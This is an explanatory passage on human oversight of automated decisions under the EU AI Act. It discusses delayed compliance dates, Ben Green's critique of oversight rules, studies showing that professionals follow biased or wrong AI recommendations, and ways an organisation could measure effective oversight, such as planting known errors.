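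The six-month minimum for logs could be too short for an investigation. The German data protection authority took almost 20 months to reject the complaint about SCHUFA. Other laws may require longer storage, and banks must keep the logs with their other regulatory records. But an employer that deleted its hiring logs after six months could lose the evidence before anyone asked for it.

Companies may also treat the duty to appoint overseers as paperwork. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. An investigator can use the chart to find out whom to question, but it is not evidence that the person could change anything.

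These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council amended the Act in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. Rules for high-risk uses such as lending, hiring and policing now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The amendments also softened a general duty to make sure staff understand AI, so organisations now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

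Even then, the Act will not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so a scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside it. Article 22 does not exclude such software.

### Green's case against human oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues that rules of this kind can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 does. Others stress that officials may overrule the software, or require officials' involvement to be meaningful. Green concluded from research on how people use algorithms that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies call for.

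If that is right, the policies do two kinds of damage. They make it easier to adopt a flawed system, because an agency can answer any criticism by promising that an official will check the results. They also shift blame from the people who chose and built the system to that official, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

From 2014 to 2019, advisers in Poland's job centres were nominally in charge of algorithmic results that they often couldn't change. The algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could formally override it, but *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

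Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting one. The public could then examine that case, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. The EDPS, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment, alongside human oversight.

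Prior approval would leave a record of who wanted the system and what they knew about its faults. But it can be nominal too, because an agency could give the public a document as misleading as the Robodebt proposal that ministers approved.

Green's evidence is also mainly about whether overseers improve decisions. An official who misses most errors may still witness misconduct or refuse an improper order. A legal requirement for human review can also help people in court, just as UnitedHealth's written promise of human review helped the plaintiffs suing it. These benefits don't justify using a bad algorithm, but an agency should consider them before removing its reviewers.

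### Do overseers correct biased recommendations?

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested human oversight of AI with 1,400 hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers gave some participants AI recommendations and others none. One AI system discriminated, and another was designed to be fair. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. In interviews and workshops, they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

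Replacing the biased system therefore did more good than asking people to supervise it. One likely reason is that a single biased recommendation can look sensible. If the software ranks a qualified man above a qualified woman, the recruiter has no obvious error to correct. The bias becomes clear only when someone compares hundreds of recommendations.

Experts also miss errors in their own fields. The EDPS describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience. In another study, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Incorrect recommendations did particular harm when they came with a simple explanation. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output. This requirement could therefore backfire if providers meet it with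 explanations that mainly make the output more convincing.

A study of real decisions is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child abuse hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had details of the call and the family's records, so they could form a view without the score. Many overseers lack both comparable information and the time to use it.

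*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small trial in which groups of specialists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants were happier with approaches that concentrated on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. Such approaches would also make better use of a loan officer's time, provided somebody had worked out where the software tends to fail.

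### Which conditions can an organisation measure?

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the decision, real freedom to override it, and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to preventing harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list, based on discussions at a 2025 seminar at the German research centre Schloss Dagstuhl. It divides the overseer's task into monitoring and intervention. For monitoring, the information must be available, and overseers must notice it and interpret it correctly. For intervention, they must be able to act, and a workable action must exist. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

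Some of these conditions are much easier to measure than others:

| Condition | Possible measure | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A way to intervene | Override a test case and see whether the result changes | Says little about whether staff would dare to do it |
| Access to information | Check which records the overseer could open, and which they did open | Opening a file is not the same as understanding it |
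| Noticing and interpreting errors | Plant known errors and count how many the overseer catches | Needs cases with a clearly right answer |
| Freedom to override | Compare the pay, targets and careers of staff who override often and rarely | Other differences between staff may explain the result |
| Fitting intentions | Interviews, and a review of targets and bonuses | People may give the answer their employer wants |
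| Less harm | Compare outcomes with and without the overseer | Slow and expensive, especially when harm is rare |

Organisations can easily count how often overseers follow the software, but this figure is hard to interpret. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers accepted its recommendation in 95% of cases. Suppose a similar system gives a yes-or-no answer in 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Officers who follow it 95% of the time overrule it 50 times. If they overrule exactly the wrong answers, no errors remain. If they choose the 50 cases at random, they will on average correct 2.5 errors and spoil 47.5 right answers:

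50 − 2.5 + 47.5 = 95 errors

The same 95% agreement rate is therefore compatible with perfect oversight and with oversight that nearly doubles the number of errors.

An organisation can distinguish between the two by planting errors. Airports insert fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage, then tell the screener whether they spotted them. The study of 1,053 Claude Code testers used the same principle. If Lena's bank planted 40 faulty recommendations and its officers caught 30, their detection rate would be 75%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The bank would also have to count how often officers overruled correct recommendations, since an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. This method works better for clear mistakes, such as another person's debts in Lena's file, than for judgements on which reasonable officers disagree.

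Written reasons are weaker evidence of understanding. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend that people justify important decisions in their own words. This may make them think harder, but they may just repeat the AI's arguments, as most of the causal-analysis specialists did. If officers were asked to record a view before seeing the AI's recommendation, an auditor could compare that view with their final decision.

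Testing individual officers would not reveal a pattern that appears only across many cases, so Gaube and colleagues propose separate layers of oversight. One person might check single decisions, while another looks for unfair patterns across decisions and a compliance officer enforces the rules. But adding overseers can worsen the problem of many hands. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other, so the roles needed clearer boundaries.

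Reduced harm is the best measure in principle, but it is difficult to apply to refusals. The bank can count the borrowers who fail to repay, but it never learns whether Lena would have repaid a loan she didn't get. To estimate how many good applicants it turns away, it would have to lend to a random sample of people it would normally refuse, and accept some losses. Without such a trial, the bank will eventually find out if an officer wrongly approves a loan, but it probably won't find out if an officer wrongly refuses Lena.
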